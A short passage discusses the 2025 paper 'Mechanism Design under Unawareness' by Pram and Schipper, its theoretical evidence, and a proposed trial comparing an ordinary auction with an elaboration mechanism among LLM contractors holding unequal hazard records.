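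*Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025), a short version of the work, describes it as a "proof of concept". The evidence consists of theorems and worked examples, not trials with people or AI agents. AI agents would handle extra rounds easily, but agents running on the same model may overlook the same hazards and so have less knowledge to pool. A trial could give bomb records to only one of two LLM contractors and compare an ordinary auction with the elaboration mechanism. It would also need runs with false records, to see whether the other contractor checks them or simply raises its bid.
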